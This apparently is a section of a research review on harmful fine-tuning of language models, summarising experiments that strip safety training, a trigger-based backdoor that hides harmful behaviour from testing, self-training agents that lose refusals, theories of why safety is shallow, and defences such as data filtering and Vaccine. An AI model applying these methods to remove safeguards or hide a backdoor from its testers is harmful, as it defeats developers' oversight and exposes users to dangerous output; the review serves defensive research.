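Even a complete count would not by itself show that Chinese institutions have a special interest in harmful fine-tuning. They publish a great deal of machine-learning research, so they would appear on many harmful fine-tuning papers even if the topic interested them no more than any other. The useful comparison is between their share of these papers and their share of all papers at the main conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR for machine learning, and ACL and EMNLP for language research. Both shares would have to use the same rule for assigning papers to institutions, because counting any author gives a higher figure than counting first authors, as Shadow Alignment illustrates.

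Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of all papers at these conferences had an author at a Chinese institution. That share, like almost any other plausible one, is well inside the ranges of 9% to 74% for attacks and 5% to 92% for defences. The affiliation count therefore can't show whether Chinese interest is unusually strong, ordinary or unusually weak.

Filling in every unknown would help, but 61 papers is a small sample. If the true share were 30%, chance alone could easily move the observed share by about 12 percentage points in either direction:

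1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 61) ≈ 0.115

A complete count would suggest a special interest only if it exceeded roughly 42%. The real threshold is higher, because this formula treats the papers as independent and many share authors.

Another comparison is with Chinese safety research in general. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Concordia AI, 2024) found an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety over seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month over the following six. Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation with an office in Beijing, counted papers and preprints with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" that studied large general-purpose models or AI models for scientific research. It excluded safety papers that used only smaller models, as well as work on AI security topics such as protecting model weights from theft, but included work on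 resistance to adversarial attacks.

Concordia AI defines Chinese research more broadly than by where the authors worked. For example, it lists ByteDance among its 11 key research groups, although the company's relevant researchers were in the United States. Each key group needed a researcher among the last two or three authors on at least three of the papers, since people in those positions usually guide the work. Most of the 11 groups were in Beijing or Shanghai, but the teams behind Targeted Vaccine and CTRAP worked in Guangzhou and Tianjin, which suggests this specialised defence research developed partly outside the main centres.

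Concordia AI's averages imply about 130 Chinese safety papers over the 13 months to May 2024. The survey's tables contain 16 attacks and defences from the same period, and at least three have no Chinese institution. Even if all the others were Chinese, they would make up only about a tenth of Concordia AI's total. Shadow Alignment is the only one confirmed as Chinese. Papers missing from the survey would raise the figure, but on this evidence harmful fine-tuning was a small part of Chinese safety research at the time.

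Research on harmful fine-tuning had become more visible by late 2025. Concordia AI's 2024 selection of notable technical papers included work on unlearning, hidden triggers in AI agents, jailbreaks and watermarking, but nothing specifically on harmful fine-tuning. Its newsletter's review of papers from June to September 2025 had a separate heading for unlearning and the prevention of malicious fine-tuning in open-weight models.

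## Experiments that removed safety training

The three earliest attack papers in Huang and colleagues' survey, from October 4 and 5, 2023, all showed that a little further training makes a chat model answer questions it used to refuse. The teams used different models and kinds of data, and only one attacked a hosted service.

### October 2023

In Shadow Alignment, Yang and colleagues tested the widest range of models. They fine-tuned eight chat models from five organisations on 100 harmful questions and answers, which took about an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). They chose chat models because base models follow instructions too poorly to be easily misused. They asked each model 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects absent from the training data. The violation rate is the share of these questions that the model answered. A filter removed the obvious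 refusals and people checked the rest. The table gives general ability as the average score on six tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, languages, reading and common sense.

| Model | Developer | Violation rate before | Violation rate after | General ability before | General ability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Meta | 0.0% | 98.5% | 47.2 | 47.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | Meta | 0.0% | 99.5% | 55.8 | 55.1 |
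| Falcon 7B | Technology Innovation Institute | 25.5% | 99.0% | 35.0 | 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 14.0% | 99.0% | 46.2 | 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | Baichuan | 18.0% | 98.0% | 49.1 | 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | Baichuan | 19.0% | 99.5% | 57.1 | 57.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | Large Model Systems Organization | 18.0% | 99.5% | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| Vicuna 13B | Large Model Systems Organization | 8.0% | 98.5% | 55.1 | 55.0 |

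Refusals make up roughly the remainder, so they fell from at least 74.5% to 2% or less. Meta had used about 100,000 examples for Llama 2's safety training, a thousand times as many as the attack needed. Even 50 examples raised the larger Llama 2 model's violation rate to 93%. The models that refused most at the start ended up no safer than the others. InternLM did no better than its competitors, though some of the researchers worked at the laboratory that made it. The attack barely reduced the models' general ability. InternLM's average score rose, perhaps because safety training had limited some of its abilities.

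Fine-tuning made the models unsafe even in a language and a conversation format that the training examples did not include. The examples were all in English, but fine-tuning raised Baichuan 2 13B's violation rate on Chinese translations of the test questions from 7% to 88%. Each example contained only one question and one answer, yet 28 of 30 longer conversations were still unsafe at the second exchange.

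An attacker could remove a model's safety training without having its weights. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) attacked GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning service, as well as the downloadable Llama 2 7B. The team came from Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research and Stanford. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions, had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5, and reported the share that scored 5 as the harmfulness rate. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

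OpenAI's screening of customer data did not block these attacks. Fine-tuning on another ten examples, which encouraged obedience but contained no harmful text, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of these examples. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing.

They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca and Dolly, two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. Alpaca raised the harmfulness rate of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 5.5% to 31.8% and that of Llama 2 from 0.3% to 16.1%. Dolly had a slightly smaller effect. Harmless data did less damage than harmful data, but it could affect customers who intended no attack. The models' resistance weakened more in some areas, including malware and fraud, than in others. Qi and colleagues suggest that a model may forget its safety training, or that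 training for helpfulness may counteract it.

Yi, Ye and colleagues (2024) studied only downloaded weights in *On the Vulnerability of Safety Alignment in Open-Access LLMs*. They worked at the University of Science and Technology of China, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Microsoft, and are not the Nankai team behind CTRAP. The results below come from the final version, published in August 2024.

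In one attack, Yi and colleagues reversed preference training, training the model to prefer the harmful answer in a pair over the safer one. The table shows how often two of their models answered requests from AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests.

| Training data | Llama 2 7B | Baichuan 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.8% | 3.7% |
| Harmful answers | 97.9% | 71.7% |
| Reversed preferences | 0.8% | 80.4% |
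| 1,000 ordinary questions and answers | 1.5% | 32.3% |

Like Qi and colleagues, Yi and colleagues found that harmless data can weaken safety. But the two teams got different results for Llama 2, whose safety Qi and colleagues noticeably weakened with Alpaca. They used different datasets, training methods and judges, any of which could explain the difference. Llama 2's resistance to reversed preferences may also be weak evidence about its safety training, because Yi and colleagues think it may result from how they configured the attack.

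Yi and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Jailbreaks worked about as well as fine-tuning on Baichuan 2, but most of the fine-tuning attacks worked better than jailbreaks on Llama 2, which was harder to jailbreak. They did not publish their code, but researchers can request it through a review process.

The downloadable models in these three papers had at most 13 billion parameters. Later that month, in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a model more than five times that size with one GPU and less than $200.

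### Reinforcement learning

Most of these attacks used answers written or generated in advance, but reinforcement learning does not need them. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring program rates each one, and training makes the highly rated answers more likely. Developers use this method to improve models at mathematics and programming, where software can check the result. DeepSeek published a widely used version that compares each answer's score with the average for all the answers to that prompt.

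In *HarmRLVR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek's method to remove safety training by rewarding harmful answers. This team, from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is separate from the one that developed Targeted Vaccine. They trained models on 64 harmful prompts without answers and compared the result with ordinary fine-tuning on answers to the same prompts. The first three columns of figures below show how often each model's answers to 300 questions from Qi and colleagues' test received the highest harm score. The last two show average accuracy on text classification and school mathematics.

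| Model | Original | After fine-tuning on harmful answers | After reinforcement learning | Accuracy, original | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.0% | 79.3% | 94.7% | 78.3% | 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.7% | 82.0% | 96.0% | 81.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0% | 74.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.0% | 83.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 88.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 33.7% | 80.7% | 93.3% | 74.3% | 82.7% |

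Reinforcement learning produced more harmful answers than ordinary fine-tuning in all five models, and only Llama 3.1 lost accuracy. With a second set of questions included, the average was 96% for reinforcement learning and 85% for ordinary fine-tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, models often kept a disclaimer or avoided a direct answer, but after reinforcement learning they treated harmful questions as routine.

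Reversed preference training again worked less well on a Llama model. Liu and colleagues measured 42% for Llama 3, whose answers often just repeated the harmful request.

They also tried to repair a tampered model by using the same prompts and rewarding refusals instead. This worked on the DeepSeek model before any attack, cutting its harmful answers from 29% to 0.4% across both sets of questions. On the tampered Llama 3, harmful answers fell only from 97% to 96%, while the score for general helpfulness fell from 7.7 to 2.7 out of 10. The method that removed the safety training therefore could not simply be run in reverse, although a different repair method might still work.

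With this attack, the attacker no longer has to obtain harmful answers but still needs a program to score what the model writes. Liu and colleagues tested the method only on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so how well it works on much larger ones is unknown.

### Agents that train on their own experience

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. Some agents improve by setting themselves tasks and training on the results. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), Shao, Ren and colleagues measured the safety of such models before and after self-training. Both lead researchers worked at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Jiao Tong University.

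Safety declined in every model that had trained on data it generated, including Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 70 billion. Shao and colleagues also trained two Qwen models this way for 200 steps, tested them every ten steps, and saw safety decline gradually. An agent that learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing websites it had previously avoided.

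The self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so a filter for harmful text would have removed nothing. The result resembles Qi and colleagues' finding with Alpaca, except that no person chose the data. Additional safety training repaired only part of the damage. It raised one Qwen model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

Some of these Qwen models started as base models, whose refusals already seem fragile, so their decline is weaker evidence about models that developers trained to refuse.

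Safety can also decline while a model's weights stay the same. Shao and colleagues gave an agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B a memory of strategies from earlier programming tasks, and its refusal rate for harmful programming requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Without the memory, the model behaved as before. The decline did not involve harmful fine-tuning, so tamper-resistant weights would not have prevented it.

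### Recent Qwen and DeepSeek models

Some open-weight models have little safety behaviour to remove. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the weakest model in Liu and colleagues' table before any attack, had received no dedicated safety training. DeepSeek made it by distillation, training a smaller model on a larger one's answers. *COSMO-RL* (2025) reports similar weakness in the 70-billion-parameter version, which it then trained for safety with reinforcement learning. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 21.8% of requests in one test and 62% in another. Afterwards, both figures were below 1%. These tests only involved sending the model requests, so they don't show whether the improvement would survive an attacker's fine-tuning.

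*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) compares 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters. It concludes that distillation and other training after pretraining may systematically weaken safety when developers pursue only general ability. This fits the experiments with harmless data, but it concerns training that developers do before release. The three safest models were Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

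A high place in that ranking doesn't show that a model resists tampering, because the comparison left the weights unchanged. Llama 2 refused every question in Yang and colleagues' test, but its safeguards still failed after an hour of training. Some models that looked safe could be broken without retraining. One attack that used only the text given to the model raised the success rate against Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct from 0.6% to 96.5%.

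Apart from OpenAI's test of its own open model, none of the fine-tuning experiments retrained a downloadable model with more than 70 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. The results make it likely that fine-tuning could also remove the refusals of the 2026 flagship models, but they don't show how much computing power that would take.

Chinese groups ran many of the experiments described above. Yi and colleagues' paper and HarmRLVR, both listed as unknown in the count of the survey's attack papers, have Chinese institutions. Qi and colleagues' paper, also listed as unknown, has none. Of the 23 attack papers, four now have a confirmed Chinese institution, seven have none and 12 remain unknown, which narrows the possible Chinese share to between 17% and 70%. The Shanghai AI Laboratory took part in three of the four confirmed papers.

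### What the scores leave out

A violation rate of 99% measures how often a model answers harmful requests, but doesn't show whether its answers would work. Two people rated the tampered Llama 2 13B's answers for Yang and colleagues and judged 76% of them extremely harmful, based only on the text. A model that no longer refuses may still lack dangerous knowledge and give confident but wrong answers. OpenAI's test, for example, found only a slight increase in biological and cybersecurity risk, according to the survey.

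Shao and colleagues' programming test measures refusals and successful attacks separately. When the Qwen agent's refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, its rate of successful attacks rose by only 20 points, from 0.6% to 20.6%. About a quarter of the requests then led to neither a refusal nor a successful attack. Counting every lost refusal as a successful attack would have more than doubled the apparent increase in successful attacks.

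An average can also hide large differences in severity. Qi and colleagues used 30 instructions from each of 11 categories that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited, so political campaigning counted as much as malware in the average.

The choice of questions affects the results just as much. Using the same judge, Yi and colleagues found that the original Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 0.8% of AdvBench questions and 43.6% of another set of forbidden questions. The definition of a harmful answer also varies. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B scored 98.5% in Yang and colleagues' test and 80% in Qi and colleagues'. Yang and colleagues counted any violation, while Qi and colleagues counted only answers with the highest mark for harmfulness, so the gap doesn't show that the first attack was stronger.

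Automatic judges add errors of their own. If the BeaverTails classifier judged a model's answers with the error rates given earlier (7.71% of harmful examples missed, 3.64% of harmless ones flagged), a true harmful share h would produce a measured score m:

m = 0.9229h + 0.0364(1 − h)

A perfectly safe model would score 3.6%, and one that always gave harmful answers would score 92.3%. A measured 5% would correspond to a true share of about 1.5%, and a measured 90% to about 97%. Errors of this size hardly affect the conclusion that an attack worked when the score rises from 5% to 90%, but they matter much more when comparing two defences that both score below 10%. The error rates may also be different for tampered models, because Huang and colleagues measured them for screening training data, and a tampered model's answers may be harder or easier to classify.

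A safety test can miss harmful behavior even with a perfect judge, because the judge sees only the answers to the test's prompts. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave differently when a request contained a secret trigger. Its harmfulness rate was 4.2% on requests without the trigger, close to the original model's 1.8%, but 63.3% on requests with it. A host that tested the model only without the trigger could have mistaken it for a safe one.

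## Why a little fine-tuning undoes safety training

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for why so few harmful examples can undo safety training. The first, elasticity, is that the pretraining data vastly outweighs the safety data. The second, drift, is that the model's internal representations shift during fine-tuning. The third, shallowness, is that safety training changes little beyond the first few words of an answer, so an attacker has little to undo.

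### Elasticity

Ji, Wang and colleagues at Peking University (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, treat a language model as a way of compressing its training data. A program can use a model's predictions to compress text, storing a token that the model gives probability q in −log₂ q bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Training lowers this number of bits, so a model that predicts a dataset well also compresses it well. The compression rate γ of a dataset is its compressed length divided by its original length, so a lower γ means better compression.

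The theorem concerns three datasets: D₁ for pretraining, D₂ for safety training and D₃ for later fine-tuning. Two ratios describe their sizes, k = |D₁|/|D₂| and l = |D₃|/|D₂|. Ji and colleagues picture the possible answers as a branching tree, which a model can represent only to a limited depth. If the tree has M end points at that depth, the normalised compression rate of dataset i is

γ̂ᵢ = log M − γᵢ

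For very large k and very small l, the theorem states that

dγ̂₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ̂₁/dl), with both derivatives positive

where Θ means "equal up to a constant factor". Ji and colleagues read this as saying that fine-tuning makes the model worse on both earlier datasets, and about k times worse on the safety data.

Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 10 million documents and safety-trains it on 10,000, so k = 1,000. A customer then fine-tunes it on 100 examples, so l = 0.01. If this shifts the rate for the pretraining data by 0.0002, the rate for the safety data should shift by about 0.2, taking the constant factor as 1. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring (the safety data) much further than the stiff one (the pretraining data).

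The proof assumes that text contains only two kinds of token and that the three datasets are unrelated. It also assumes that the probabilities of answers in each dataset follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few answers are common and most are rare. Ji and colleagues call this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

The proof has a more serious problem with signs. The paper describes a smaller γ̂ as better compression, but by its own definition γ̂ rises as compression improves. The calculation for the pretraining data also drops a term as large as the one it keeps. To see the effect, let X₁, X₂ and X₃ be the weights that the three datasets give to an answer. Under the theorem's assumptions they are independent and have the same mean, μ. At l = 0, each derivative is proportional to

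μ(aᵢ − 1/(k + 1)), where aᵢ is the average of Xᵢ/(kX₁ + X₂)

Because ka₁ + a₂ = 1, it follows that

k · dγ̂₁/dl + dγ̂₂/dl = 0

The rate for the safety data does change k times as fast, but in the opposite direction, and the safety data becomes easier to compress. Adding unrelated text evens out the model's probabilities, which slightly helps a small dataset. This objection comes from a direct calculation using the paper's definitions, not from a published critique, and it doesn't affect the experiments.

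Even if its signs were corrected, the theorem would describe a different situation from an attack. An attacker's examples contradict the safety data, whereas D₃ is unrelated to it. The theorem also assumes the model fits all three datasets together, but real fine-tuning happens after the other training and usually includes no pretraining text.

The experiments tested two predictions. One, resistance, is that a model is easier to move back towards its earlier behaviour than away from it. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on a dataset in three equal parts and saved a copy after each part. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and later copies on the answers of earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss (a measure of how badly the model predicts its training data) in all 27 comparisons. On safety data the gap was often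 tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327 for Llama 2 13B. The earlier copies may also have written more predictable answers, which could explain the lower loss without resistance.

Rebound means that a model with more safety training loses its safety faster. Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers from BeaverTails, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster and ended up less safe. The decline later levelled off. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained models on positive film reviews and then negative ones, and when they reversed the order.

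This result fits poorly with the theorem, in which more safety data reduces k and should make safety more durable. Models with higher scores may simply have had more to lose. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on insecure code, where models with better initial alignment lost more of it (a correlation of −0.60). But this doesn't explain why Ji and colleagues' best-trained models finished below the others.

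Rebound was stronger in larger models. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones deteriorated faster at first and more slowly later, and a 72-billion-parameter version also rebounded in the film-review test. Ji and colleagues also compared copies of TinyLlama saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining, and those with more pretraining declined faster at first. A film-review test with copies saved after 0.1 to 1 trillion tokens showed the same pattern. These experiments are the closest to elasticity's central claim, but larger and longer-trained models may learn faster from any new data, which would produce the same curves without any pull towards pretraining.

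The content of the pretraining data may matter as well as its amount. In a small artificial setting, *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of an unwanted behaviour appeared in pretraining. On the harder of two tasks, more of the behaviour in pretraining made later misalignment spread further beyond the fine-tuning task, but on the easier task it made no difference.

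### A test of elasticity from 2026

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) tested rebound again in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*. They are a different team from the survey's and work at the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Tsinghua University and the University of Tokyo. They trained base models on 8,192 safe answers and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, no matter how long the safety training had lasted. This confirms that rebound happens, but not that more safety training speeds it up.

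They also found that less varied safety data makes models lose their safety faster. They made four sets of safe answers to the same prompts: one fixed refusal, ten refusal templates, ordinary safe answers, and safe answers in ten styles. Models trained on the less varied sets lost their safety faster even when all the models started out equally safe and were then fine-tuned on the harmless Alpaca dataset. The elasticity theorem doesn't predict this difference because it uses only the sizes of the datasets.

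Their own theory does. Let s be the probability of a safe answer. Let N₊ be the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens when the answer will turn out safe, and N₋ the same sum for unsafe answers. In the simplest case, and leaving out scale factors, the model's tendency to move back is

rebound = −sN₊ + (1 − s)N₋

N₊ is 1 at the first token if every safe answer opens with the same token, and 0.1 if there are ten equally likely openings. For a model that nearly always answers safely, the first term dominates, so a single stock refusal produces about ten times the backward push that ten varied openings do. Huang, Chen and Dong could not measure these forces directly in a large model, and they present the experiments only as consistent with the theory.

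Safety training still had measurable effects after models returned to unsafe behaviour. Researchers chose copies of Gemma 2 2B whose safety had fallen back to the base model's level and measured the log-probability per token of the original safety data, where values closer to zero are better. In one run, the base model scored −1.376, while copies that had earlier received 128 steps of safety training scored −1.152 and those that had received 1,024 steps scored −1.041. Copies with more earlier safety training also relearned safety faster. A pull towards the pretraining data can't by itself explain this lasting difference.

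The same effect occurs in repaired models. Models that had learned misaligned behaviour and then unlearned it with harmless data relapsed after only a few steps of harmful training, so a safety test alone would not measure how easily a repaired model can relapse.

Individual examples also differ in how strongly they trigger reversion. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) links reversion mainly to examples with large gradients, which call for the biggest changes to the weights. This is another reason dataset size is too crude a measure.

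### Drift

The Georgia Tech experiment on Llama 2 7B in Huang and colleagues' survey also tracked what happened inside the model. The team first trained the base version on 1,000 safety examples until its loss on them was almost zero. After fine-tuning it on sentiment data with a harmful share p, they measured two more quantities. Alignment loss is the fine-tuned model's loss on the original safety examples. Embedding drift is the distance between the model's internal representations of those examples before and after fine-tuning:

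drift = ‖h_after(x) − h_before(x)‖

Here h(x) is the list of numbers that the model's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, produce for a safety example x.

Both quantities rose with p, as did the harmful score. When the team ran the same test on a version without safety training, its alignment loss began high and stayed flat, and its representations moved less. This suggests that harmful data removes something that safety training had added.

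A second experiment compared training on harmful data alone with training on sentiment data alone. Training on harmful data lowered the model's loss on harmful examples, including ones outside the training data. Training on sentiment data slightly raised that loss and barely affected the harmful score. Huang and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning weakens the safe answers and revives harmful ones. Defences such as Vaccine and RepNoise each target one of these effects.

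Drift increases alongside harmfulness, but a single distance doesn't show which of the many changes in the model caused it to stop refusing. It can also hide differences between kinds of training data. The survey cites Leong and colleagues, who found that explicitly harmful examples disturb different layers from examples that teach a model to be obedient. The sentiment data may also not be harmless in other setups, because the team chose a low learning rate partly to keep the harmful score from rising much.

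### The first few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared models before and after safety training. The lead author, Xiangyu Qi, had also led the 2023 attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The new team, from Princeton and Google DeepMind, gave each model a harmful question and part of a harmful answer, and compared the probabilities for the next token. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

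D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log[p(y)/q(y)]

where p and q are the probabilities that the safety-trained and base models give to token y. A value of zero means that the two models make identical predictions. For both Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards. Safety training had mostly changed how answers begin.

The base models already tended to continue a refusal once it had started. Llama 2's base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 test questions, but to only 2.1% when the answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Gemma's rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A developer can therefore make a model look safe by teaching it little more than an opening phrase.

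Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama 2 produced harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With 40 tokens, it did so in 57.0%. To see why, suppose a model opens with "Sure" 0.1% of the time and, after that opening, completes the harmful answer 90% of the time. The overall risk is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%. Raising only the first probability to 90% increases the risk to 81%.

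Fine-tuning changes the opening of an answer most. A safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, so training examples that begin that way produce a high loss and large changes to the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. When they penalised changes to the first five tokens during training, full harmful fine-tuning raised the rate to only 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This result is stronger evidence than the divergence measurements because it shows that protecting the opening prevents most of the damage.

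Two later papers explain why safety training mainly affects the beginning of a response. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to a training signal that weakens at later positions. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves a version of this under its assumptions. If a base model would already continue a refusal once it has begun, training on refusals does little to change its later predictions.

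In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Indiana University, Tsinghua and Nanyang Technological University, studied what remains inside a model after it stops refusing. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until neither produced harmful answers on their test, then fine-tuned every weight on 100 harmless Alpaca examples. Even when the extra safety training had used 10,000 examples, the rate of harmful answers rose to 59.6% for Llama and 67.5% for Qwen.

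The fine-tuned Llama still produced an internal signal favouring refusal, but a signal favouring compliance was now stronger. Training on ten safety examples brought the rate of harmful answers back to zero in both models. Starting Llama's answers with a refusal phrase, without further training, lowered its rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had disrupted the connection between recognising a harmful request and refusing it.

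In one of their experiments, copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of the preference for refusal at the first token. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the final layer almost directly determines the next token, so nearly any difference between two models would transfer this way. The quick repair is better evidence, but it may not work after deliberate attacks. The HarmRLVR team tried to repair a tampered Llama 3 with reinforcement learning and failed almost completely.

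### Where the accounts diverge

All three accounts imply that safety training leaves most of what a model learned in pretraining intact, and they can all be partly true. They differ on what should make safety last.

| Account | What should make safety training more durable |
|---|---|
| Elasticity | More safety data relative to the pretraining data, or cleaner pretraining data |
| Drift | Training that keeps internal representations stable under later updates |
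| Shallowness | Training that affects the whole answer, not only its opening |

More safety data seems to help a little. Guo and colleagues compared models given either 256 or 10,000 safety examples before the same harmless fine-tuning. The larger set lowered the final harmful rate from 85.7% to 59.6% for Llama and from 72.4% to 67.5% for Qwen. This is consistent with the elasticity theorem's emphasis on dataset size, but not with the claim that more safety training makes rebound worse. Even with the larger set, both models still answered most harmful requests.

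The accounts also differ on harmless data. Under the elasticity theorem, any unrelated dataset disturbs the model by an amount that depends on the dataset's size. If the shallowness account is right, the damage should depend on whether the data changes how answers begin. Qi and colleagues found that training on dialogue summaries raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%, but Gemma's only from 1.8% to 2.0%. Training on school mathematics had little effect on either model. Dataset size can't explain why the same summaries harmed one model and not the other, but the experiment doesn't show that the way the summaries begin was responsible.

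Drift predicts a general movement of the model's representations, while shallowness predicts a more local disruption. Guo and colleagues found the sharpest safety-related change in the last layers, which favours shallowness. But their models and training settings differed from Georgia Tech's, and nobody has yet compared the two measurements on the same fine-tuned model.

The most direct improvement is to make safety training deeper, which developers can already do. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 on 256 examples in which an answer begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Attacks that started the model's answer with five harmful tokens then succeeded in only 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of the training examples and roughly tripled the total suppression of unsafe tokens across an answer. But depth alone is not enough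 to stop deliberate harmful fine-tuning, which still broke Qi and colleagues' deeper model, although it often did less damage than before.

The prospects for durable safety training look worse if the elasticity explanation is right, because no developer can produce as much safety data as pretraining data. Ji and colleagues suggest cleaning the pretraining data instead, which would be expensive. They also warn that cheap methods of reversing safety training would favour attackers when developers publish weights.

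Another theory suggests that some defences only delay the damage. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even when harmless fine-tuning initially avoids the parts of the model that matter for safety, the curvature of the training problem gradually steers it into them. The paper derives a loss of alignment that grows with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training time would multiply the loss by 16. A defence that looks successful after a short run could therefore fail abruptly in a longer one.

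None of these theories proves that durable safety training is impossible, because none sets an upper limit on the number of fine-tuning steps an attacker might need. They also don't guarantee a minimum number of steps.

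## Defences and how they work

Developers can protect a model at four stages: when they choose its pretraining text, during safety training, while a customer's fine-tuning job runs, and after the job ends. Only work done in the first two stages stays in a downloaded copy, and an attacker may still undo it.

### Filtering the pretraining text

Knowledge from pretraining is hard to remove later, so filtering keeps hazardous material out of the pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues used a multi-stage filter for their Deep Ignorance models, which withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the biology that had been left out. According to Casper and colleagues, the filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The filter also removed many harmless documents.

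Filtering doesn't always work. Casper and colleagues cite a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. It is hard to tell why one filter succeeds and another fails, because developers often don't publish how much text they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering. Removing a whole area of science seems to give more durable protection than removing a narrow topic. Moonshot has tried removing cyberattack material, but it is unclear whether a filter can separate dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge in fields such as computer security, where attackers and defenders need to understand many of the same flaws.

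A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and then has to start again from scratch. The filter also has to work in all the languages found in web text. Larger models may learn more from the few hazardous documents the filter misses. O'Brien and colleagues' models were about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3, so their result is weak evidence about a model of that size.

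### Training a model to resist later training

Filtering does little to protect refusals, so most proposals for protecting them change safety training or fine-tuning. Changing safety training appeals to companies that host fine-tuning because they only have to do it once, rather than for every customer.

Four of the best-known defences of this kind are Vaccine, RepNoise, TAR and Booster. Each adds something to the objective, the quantity that safety training minimises. The papers use different symbols, but all four defences can be written in the same notation.

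| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | The model's weights |
| f(w) | Loss on safety examples (harmful requests paired with refusals); low when the model refuses reliably |
| h(w) | Loss on harmful examples (harmful requests paired with compliant answers); low when the model complies readily |
| r(w) | Loss on ordinary harmless text; low when the model is capable |
| ∇h(w) | Gradient of h: the direction in which changing the weights raises h fastest |
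| ‖ ‖ | Length of a vector |
| α | Size of a simulated training step |
| λ | Weight given to an added term |

An attacker's fine-tuning repeatedly moves the weights a small distance against ∇h(w), which lowers h.

**Vaccine.** Huang, Hu and Liu (2024), in *Vaccine*, respond to the drift in internal representations that they had observed after harmful fine-tuning. During safety training, they disturb the outputs of the model's attention layers and train the model to refuse anyway:

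minimise over w: the maximum of f(w, ε) over all ε with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ

Here ε is the disturbance, ρ is its maximum size, and f(w, ε) is the safety loss under that disturbance. Each training step runs the model twice. The first run finds the most damaging disturbance, which is approximately ρ times the gradient of the safety loss divided by that gradient's length. The second run updates the weights to keep the loss low despite the disturbance. Vaccine needs safety examples but no harmful answers.

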